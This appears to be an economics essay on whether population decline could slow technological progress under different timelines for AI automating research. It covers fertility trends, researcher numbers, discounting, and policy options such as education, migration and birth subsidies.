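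Hiroshima had more residents in 1955 than before the atomic bomb destroyed much of it in 1945, but the rest of Japan could help it recover. A world that had lost billions of people would have no outside help. A catastrophe on that scale would also kill many researchers, so it could slow innovation even if fertility were high.

### How depopulation could slow AI

Population and AI may not be separate trends, though the argument so far has treated them that way. Geruso and Spears warn that a much smaller population could slow or even stop progress towards the technologies that are supposed to make people less necessary.

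Depopulation could greatly prolong a stall in AI research automation that it did not cause. Once AI's share of the economy stops rising, AI spending can grow only as fast as total output. If the population shrinks by 1% a year and TFP grows by 1.25%, output grows by only about 0.9% a year. A tenfold increase in AI spending then takes almost 260 years, compared with 78 years at 3% growth.

A smaller population also means fewer customers. Spears has stressed this in several interviews, because many people assume that others only compete with them for a fixed supply of goods. Many activities have large fixed costs, which stay the same however many people benefit. A bakery will not open for one customer, because one customer's purchases would not cover its fixed costs. Training an AI model is also a fixed cost. A model that costs $10 billion to train costs $10 per user if a billion people use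 it, and $20 per user if half as many do. Companies could make up for this if each person used AI more, as has happened so far.

Depopulation's effects matter only if AI takes a long time to automate research. World population will probably keep growing until at least the 2050s, and AI companies can recruit talented people from other fields long after the total number of researchers has peaked. Shortages of young workers may speed up automation for a while, as Acemoglu and colleagues found in countries with low birth rates. But if AI has not automated research by the end of the century, smaller markets and research budgets could delay that automation further.

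### How AI could change birth rates

AI might make raising children easier. Robots could do much of the housework and childcare, and AI tutors could make education cheaper. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, Spears agreed that birth rates would probably rise if having a child were no trouble at all. But he found it hard to see this happening soon, and added that AI might also offer new ways to be happy that compete with having children.

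Making parenthood cheaper or more convenient has not raised birth rates much so far. Spears told Clearer Thinking that women who win the lottery do not go on to have larger families. Sweden and Norway have more generous family policies than the United States but a lower fertility rate (1.4 against 1.6). Washing machines and infant formula saved parents a lot of work, yet birth rates kept falling.

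Artificial wombs might not change this either. Spears imagines a button that produces a baby without a pregnancy, and doubts that people would press it often enough to bring fertility back to two, because they would still face years of parenting. His examples are weaker evidence about AI that could share the work of parenting, since no past invention has come close to doing that.

Even if AI did raise birth rates, the extra births would do little for innovation. A child born in 2035 would start a research career in about 2063. A robot that parents trust with a baby would need considerable skill and judgement, so by the time most families could afford one, AI would probably be doing much of the world's research.

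The opposite combination, in which AI companions and entertainment lower birth rates but AI cannot replace researchers, is more worrying. This could happen because companions and entertainment require far less ability than an automated scientist, and many people already use them. If research automation then stalled, AI would have made the demographic slowdown worse. AI could also reduce the number of researchers sooner than lower birth rates would, by putting students off research. Someone who expects AI to take over science within ten years has little reason to spend those years on a doctorate.

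### What if AI still needs people?

Depopulation can slow innovation even without a stall if AI works alongside researchers instead of replacing them. Spears told the economics writer James Pethokoukis that many technologies have made people more productive, and that if AI does the same, having fewer people is an even bigger loss.

Suppose AI makes every researcher five times as productive, so 100 researchers do the work of 500. If depopulation reduces their number to 60, they do the work of 300. The world then loses the work of 200 unassisted researchers, compared with a loss of 40 if there were no AI. But total research effort is still three times what the original 100 would manage without AI.

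Research effort would be higher than today but well below what a larger population could have achieved with the same AI, so whether this counts as a threat depends on which comparison matters. Spears cares about the comparison with a larger population. He objects to the idea that progress can ever be "good enough", because people still die of diseases that future researchers could learn to cure. Someone who only wants innovation to continue at today's pace would be less worried, at least for a while. If the number of researchers shrank by 1% a year, a one-time fivefold gain in productivity would keep research effort above its old path of 4% annual growth for about 33 years.

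The answer also depends on what counts as a stall. Suppose AI does nine tenths of research by 2040, but people still have to do the rest in 2090. If research automation means full automation, it has stalled, and the original argument still holds. This kind of stall would be easy to miss, because AI could make famous discoveries every month while the number of people limited progress in medicine or engineering. If automation means only that AI does most research, it has succeeded, but depopulation can still slow innovation.

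Even full automation would not remove the problem of smaller markets. In the Hear This Idea interview, the host gave the example of a disease that affects one person in five million. In a world of a million people, no doctor could make a living specialising in it. Spears doubts that AI would replace the missing customers, since it may not want what people want.

AI would make smaller markets less of a problem by making research cheaper. If developing a treatment cost a tenth as much, a tenth as many patients could pay for it. As long as the cost of research falls faster than the population, smaller markets should not prevent new products.

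### Is counting on AI a gamble?

Geruso and Spears think it would be reckless to assume that technology will solve the problem in time. They accept that the world may be heading for great abundance, but warn that "depopulation could win the race". They ask whether anyone should be confident that robotic wombs, artificial nannies and minds without human bodies will arrive within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has fallen too far. Writing about their later book, *After the Spike*, the philosopher Richard Chappell similarly says that AI might make up for the missing people, but that he would not want to bet the future of civilisation on it.

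AI has made so much progress since Geruso and Spears wrote their chapter in 2023 that 300 years now looks like a very long time to wait for automated research. But the objection does not require a stall to be likely, because a slowdown lasting centuries would be a very large loss. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason, even though most houses never burn down.

Others think advanced AI would remove this worry, because companies could copy AI researchers cheaply and would never run short of them. Technology would then improve whether the world had one billion people or ten billion. On this view, even Japan and South Korea, where ageing is already a serious problem, only have to get through a decade or so before automation relieves the strain.

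That is probably right if advanced AI arrives soon and people keep control of it, but it is no reason to ignore the possibility that AI takes much longer. Both sides could accept that depopulation matters mainly if automation stalls. They disagree about how likely a stall is and whether it is worth preparing for one.

Preparing is difficult because nobody knows how to raise fertility back to replacement. Spears told Pethokoukis that "nobody has a turnkey solution" and that it is too early to propose laws. He wants more research and public discussion, and compares the situation to climate science six decades ago, when it made sense to study the problem but would have been a mistake to ban the internal combustion engine. Research and discussion cost little, so even a fairly small chance of a long stall could justify them. The gamble objection gives less support to expensive birth incentives,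 which might not work even if AI did stall.

Spears told Hear This Idea that the most important argument for avoiding depopulation is the value of the good lives that people would otherwise have lived. That argument doesn't depend on innovation, so AI that did all the world's research would not refute it, although such AI could make those lives better.

Better education would increase innovation sooner than more births would. A child who is ten in 2027 could start a research career in 2045, and many talented children now have no realistic chance of one. Educating them would be worthwhile even if AI automated research on schedule. If governments waited until 2050 to see whether research automation had stalled, and then raised birth rates immediately, the additional children would not start research careers until about 2078.

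## How much weight does the risk deserve under different AI timelines?

The weight this risk deserves depends mainly on the chance that AI will not automate research until about 2100 or later. In the illustration below, a 5% chance of such a delay gives an expected loss of about 2% of the technology the world would otherwise have had, and a 50% chance gives about 20%.

### An illustration

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year until 2050 and then shrinks by 1% a year. With the parameter values used earlier (λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4), TFP grows by 1.25% a year until 2050 and more and more slowly after that. The size of the loss from this slowdown depends on when AI takes over research.

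| AI automates research | TFP compared with its steady path | TFP compared with 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | No shortfall | – |
| 2060 | 2% below | 1.1 times |
| 2075 | 9% below | 1.2 times |
| 2100 | 25% below | 1.4 times |
| 2150 | 54% below | 1.6 times |

Technology keeps improving between 2050 and 2150 in every row, but at the old pace TFP would have risen 3.5-fold by 2150.

The next table weights these shortfalls by three sets of made-up probabilities, for short, medium and long AI timelines.

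| AI timelines | By 2050 | In 2060 | In 2100 | In 2150 | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% | About 2% |
| Medium | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | About 8% |
| Long | 30% | 20% | 25% | 25% | About 20% |

For medium timelines, the expected shortfall is 10% of 2, plus 10% of 25, plus 10% of 54, or 8.1. The two late dates have a combined probability of only 20% but account for 98% of that total, and 2150 alone accounts for two-thirds. Even with short timelines, a 5% chance of a late date accounts for 95% of the expected shortfall.

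Whether AI automates research in 2028 or 2045 therefore makes no difference in this example. Evidence about the chance of very late automation matters much more, because moving five percentage points of probability from 2150 to before 2050 lowers the expected shortfall by 2.7 points.

The LEAP experts' answers fall between the medium and long sets. They imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 20% between 2050 and 2065, 20% between 2065 and 2100, and 20% after 2100. Applying these probabilities to the dates in the first table gives an expected shortfall of 13% to 16%. For the reasons given earlier, the panel's dates may be too late for desk work and too early for laboratory work. Something close to the medium set seems reasonable for research as a whole, though the long set is still plausible for the experimental sciences.

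The shortfalls also depend on when researcher numbers peak. If they peak in 2070 instead of 2050, TFP is 2% below its steady path in 2080 and 25% below in 2120. With the AI dates unchanged, the later peak lowers the expected shortfall from 8% to less than 6% for medium timelines and from 20% to 14% for long ones. A peak in 2040 would raise the expected shortfall for medium timelines to about 10%.

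Two simplifications affect the estimate in opposite directions. Researcher growth has already slowed in rich countries, and if it averaged only 2% a year from 2027, TFP would be almost 4% below its steady path by 2050. But AI will probably do part of research long before it does all of it. If AI took over half of research tasks in 2060 and no more until 2150, the shortfall in 2150 would be 47% instead of 54%, assuming that no task can replace another. If it took over nine-tenths, the shortfall would be 21%.

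### Adding up the losses over time

The shortfall when AI takes over research excludes the losses in earlier years. Assuming output per person falls short by the same percentage as TFP, the cumulative loss from 2050 is less than a month's output if AI takes over in 2060, about five years' output if it does so in 2100, and about 25 years' output if it does so in 2150. Under medium timelines, the possibility of AI taking over research only in 2150 accounts for more than four-fifths of the expected cumulative loss.

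Discounting has the opposite effect. Economists often give less weight to benefits and losses the further away they are. The Brown University economist David Weil points out in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (2024) that standard discount rates make events a century from now almost unimportant. At a rate of 3% a year, a loss in 2150 counts for about a fortieth as much as the same loss today, and a loss in 2100 for about a ninth. At this rate, the 2100 row of the first table contributes twice as much to the medium total as the 2150 row, and both contributions are small.

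Many people reject this kind of discounting because it treats people's suffering as less important merely because they are born later. Someone who discounts at market rates can largely ignore the demographic slowdown under any of the three timelines, while someone who does not discount at all also has to consider what happens after 2150.

### Very long stagnation

A percentage shortfall can never exceed 100%, so it is a poor measure of how long a slowdown lasts, which is the focus of MacAskill's argument in What We Owe The Future. In the earlier example (a 90% chance of 200 years and a 10% chance of 10,000), the 10,000-year case accounts for 1,000 of the 1,180 expected years.

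He gave several reasons why stagnation might last that long. Only one country has to restart technological progress, but much of the world already shares a culture, and that culture could turn against science. A shrinking population would also make it harder for an unusual society to restart progress alone. Repeated catastrophes could interrupt each recovery.

Lifland put the chance of stagnation lasting 10,000 years or more at less than 2%. For culture to hold back progress that long, the world would have to become uniform and stay that way for millennia, which he thought less than 5% likely. He found repeated catastrophes a more plausible cause, but in that case he would rather prevent them or prepare to rebuild afterward than try to keep technology advancing.

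MacAskill and Lifland also differ on the probability of stagnation. Multiplying each man's probability by his expected length of stagnation gives about 410 years for MacAskill (35% of 1,180) and 30 years for Lifland (5% of 600). MacAskill's figure is only a rough guide, since he offered the 90% and 10% as an example.

If the main worry is extinction, expected length also overstates how much the unlikely, very long stagnation matters. MacAskill feared that a stagnant world would be stuck with technology dangerous enough to destroy it and too primitive to protect it. If such a world has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the risk is 18% over 200 years, and extinction is almost certain over 10,000. Weighting these two cases by MacAskill's probabilities of 90% and 10% gives a total risk of about 26%. The 10,000-year case accounts for about 38% of that risk, compared with 85% of the expected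 years.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons why faster progress could make humanity safer overall, even if it raises the risk in the short run. First, humanity spends less time at each level of technology. If one level carries a risk of 0.1% a year, passing through it in 50 years instead of 100 cuts the total risk from about 10% to about 5%. Second, richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall. Faster growth would bring the safer period forward.

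Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology. This reduces risk only if the danger comes from living with a technology, because arriving sooner does not avoid the danger of inventing it.

### Does a larger population only speed up history?

The economist Kevin Kuruc questions whether slower innovation makes anyone worse off. In slides titled *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (2023), he imagines a world with two levels of technology, low and high. Reaching the high level takes 100,000 person-years of effort, so a population of 100 gets there in 1,000 years and a population of 500 in 200 years.

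The larger population gets the new technology 800 years sooner, but this doesn't make it better off, because people in both worlds live exactly 100,000 person-years without the technology. Kuruc numbers people by their order of birth and assumes that each lives for one period. In both worlds, the first 100,000 people have the low technology and person 100,001 has the high technology, but the larger population reaches person 100,001 sooner.

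The number of people who ever live is therefore what matters, and it depends on what could end humanity. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone in year 500. By then, the population of 100 will have lived 50,000 person-years without ever reaching the high technology. The population of 500 will have lived 250,000 person-years, including 150,000 with the high technology. In this case the larger population is clearly better.

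If the high technology kills everyone soon after its invention, as in Kuruc's model of dangerous AI, both populations live 100,000 person-years, and the larger one dies out sooner. The result is similar if the new technology lets a single malicious person destroy the world and one person in 100,000 would do it. A larger population produces that person sooner, but on average after the same number of lives.

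By this reasoning, the value of adding a person is the probability that humanity ends from an outside cause, multiplied by how good the last person's life is. *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2024) cites a forecasting study in which superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 but only a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes. If technology will always cause nearly all the risk, speeding up history is worth very little.

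The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion about progress in general in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If humanity ends on a fixed date, bringing all progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, higher quality. If progress also brings the end forward by a year, humanity loses a year. Ord does not say which case is more likely, and he treats whether progress is better than stasis as a separate question.

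That distinction matters for depopulation, because in Jones's model a shrinking population eventually brings progress almost to a halt. Kuruc instead interprets the harm as people ceasing to exist. Growth ends because hardly anyone is left to find new ideas, so few people are left to suffer from the lack of growth.

The illustration at the start of this section gives almost the same result. Suppose researchers are a fixed share of a population that shrinks by 1% a year from 2050. By 2150, TFP is 1.60 times its 2050 level, compared with 1.78 times if the population stays constant. But the constant population lives as many person-years between 2050 and 2113 as the shrinking one does between 2050 and 2150, and its TFP in 2113 is 1.56 times the 2050 level. After the same number of person-years, the shrinking population has slightly better technology because its researchers duplicate less of each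 other's work.

This small advantage depends on λ being below 1, and Kuruc knows of no strong evidence that this holds when a whole population grows or shrinks. Loss of knowledge favors larger populations, because people then benefit from living soon after a discovery. With a λ of 0.75, he finds that smaller populations still give each person better technology if 0.1% of knowledge disappears each year, but larger populations do if the loss is 0.3%. Nobody has measured the rate of loss well enough to tell which case applies.

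AI changes the argument because people would no longer be the only source of ideas. If AI automates research at a date that depends little on population, a larger population before then mainly means that more people live before the new technology arrives. Kuruc finds the same in the extreme case where population has no effect on innovation. If the total number of people who will ever live is fixed, it is better for more of them to be born later.

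A slowdown is still a loss for people alive today. Kuruc accepts that faster innovation would benefit them during their own lives, but in his calculation equal losses to other people cancel that benefit. A patient who needs a cure by 2060 has little reason to accept that trade-off. His argument is also not a case against larger populations if they lead to more lives in total, which he thinks they probably do.

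### Which responses would work in time?

Some responses to a demographic slowdown take much longer than others to produce any research. The dates below are rough estimates for responses that start in 2027.

| Response | First additional research | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More research funding | Within about 3 years | Too few qualified people to hire |
| Migration of trained researchers | Within about 3 years | Political opposition |
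| University places for talented 18-year-olds | About 2037 | Schooling before university |
| Better schools for ten-year-olds | About 2045 | Cost and quality of teaching |
| More births | About 2055 | No proven policy |

Additional births are the only response on this list that would probably come too late under medium timelines, in which AI has a 70% chance of automating research by 2050. Under short timelines, they have at least a 90% chance of coming too late.

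Weil makes a similar case against using fertility policy to speed up innovation. He calls producing more people "a relatively inefficient way to produce more scientists" and considers better education much simpler. He also cites projections from the Wittgenstein Centre, a population research institute, in which world population starts to fall in 2075 but the number of people with a secondary education keeps rising until at least 2100. So the supply of people who could train as researchers need not shrink with the population this century.

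He estimates that raising US fertility from 1.71, its level in 2019, to replacement would require about $5,300 a year for every child under 18. With 73 million children, the total is roughly $387 billion a year, or about half of the US defence budget at the time. The country had about 3.75 million births in 2019, and reaching replacement would add about 860,000, at some $450,000 each. Even if one in 100 of the additional children became a researcher, each additional researcher would cost about $45 million. Much of the money would benefit families who would have had children anyway, but the policy would be a very expensive way to increase research.

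Migration is faster but politically difficult. Weil finds it hard to imagine the eurozone accepting five times as many migrants as in 2019, and even that would offset only part of the cost of ageing. Research needs far fewer people than a pension system, so visas for scientists and students could help without migration on that scale.

### Fertility policy as insurance

Even if a stall is unlikely, fertility policy might be worth having as insurance against one. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner makes a similar argument about public debt. He thinks governments should not budget for a windfall from AI, even though some experts put the odds of one close to 100%.

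Geruso and Spears add that waiting could make the problem harder to solve. People may regard whatever population they grew up with as normal, so it might be hard to persuade them that a larger one would be better. If humanity can stop the decline but not reverse it, stopping it sooner leaves a larger population. They also cite work by the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues on a "low fertility trap", in which jobs, housing and people's wishes adapt to small families. Waiting also delays the search for a policy that works. If that search took 20 years and a successful policy started in 2047, the first additional researchers would begin work in about 2075.

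The next table gives the expected shortfall in TFP that the insurance would cover. It repeats the calculation from the start of this section for three paths of researcher numbers after 2050.

| Researcher numbers after 2050 | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink by 1% a year | 1.9% | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Stay constant | 1.7% | 7.2% | 17.9% |
| Grow by 2% a year | 1.1% | 4.6% | 11.3% |

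The second row shows roughly the most that a return to replacement fertility could achieve, because it leaves out the decades before the additional children could start work. Even so, the expected shortfall falls by only about a tenth. Most of the loss comes from the number of researchers no longer growing, which replacement fertility would not reverse.

Growth of 2% a year in the number of researchers would help much more, but if the population shrank by 1% a year, the share of people doing research would have to rise by about 3% a year. That share would have to become about 4.5 times as large over 50 years and about 20 times as large over a century. Better education and more research funding might achieve the 50-year increase, but probably not the 100-year one.

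Replacement fertility becomes more valuable if a stall lasts for centuries. After 300 years, TFP would be 2.6 times its 2050 level with a constant number of researchers and 1.9 times with a shrinking number, and the gap would keep growing. Fertility policy is therefore useful as insurance against a very long stall but would help little with one that ends by 2100.

It is also unclear whether governments can raise fertility enough to insure against this risk. Weil thinks rich countries certainly have the means to raise it to replacement, at less cost to their economies than a major war. Geruso and Spears are more doubtful. Among countries with reliable records, they found 27 where women in some cohort born since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lifetimes. In none of those countries has the average risen back above 2.

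No government in these countries seems to have spent as much as Weil's calculation requires, so the record does not prove him wrong. But his estimate assumes that the modest effects of small programmes would continue at a much larger scale. He reports that large expansions have mainly led women to have children earlier and closer together, rather than to have more children.

China's one-child policy did great harm, and its uncertain effect on the population suggests that even harsh policies have limited control over births. Geruso and Spears note that China's fertility rate had already fallen to around 2.5 when the government adopted the policy in 1980. Sumner adds that the birth rate then rose and stayed above its 1980 level until 1993. He does not rule out an effect, since officials forced some women to have abortions.

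Fear of depopulation could also lead to coercion. A colleague in public health warned Geruso and Spears that politicians could use it to justify repressive policies, and they took the warning seriously. A government that considers higher birth rates essential to survival may be tempted to restrict contraception or abortion, as France did in 1920.

AI makes policies to raise fertility harder to plan. Sumner describes rapid AI progress as an event horizon beyond which nobody can forecast fertility. If robots did nearly all the work, people might prefer new entertainment to having children, or they might centre their lives on large families. A subsidy designed around today's housing costs and careers could be useless in either case.

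If innovation is the only concern, short timelines justify little more than research into why birth rates fall and what might raise them. Medium timelines also justify investing in education, migration and research funding. Large birth subsidies are hard to justify for the sake of innovation under any of the three timelines, unless one gives substantial weight to a stall lasting centuries.

### Reasons other than innovation

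Other reasons for caring about population, such as the value of the additional lives themselves, do not depend on when AI automates research. Geruso and Spears calculate that if world fertility settled at 1.66, the US rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Someone who believes that each additional good life makes the world better would regard this as an enormous loss, but someone who cares only about how well people live on average would not.

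Ageing is a more immediate concern. Weil calculates that consumption per person in South Korea will be 27.5% lower in 2050 than it would be if the age structure stayed as it was in 2020. Higher birth rates would not help in time, because children also need support. Weil expects higher birth rates to worsen government budgets for at least three decades. The strain is greatest during the transition to an older population. Once the age structure has settled, even a population shrinking by 2% a year would consume only 7.5% less per person than one of constant size, if people of all ages have the same needs.

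Environmental concerns favour a smaller population, since fewer people use fewer resources. But population decline may come too late to do much about climate change. Weil cites work by Kuruc and colleagues showing that emissions per person must fall close to zero by the end of this century to meet climate targets. By the time lower birth rates had greatly reduced the population, each person would be adding very little to warming.
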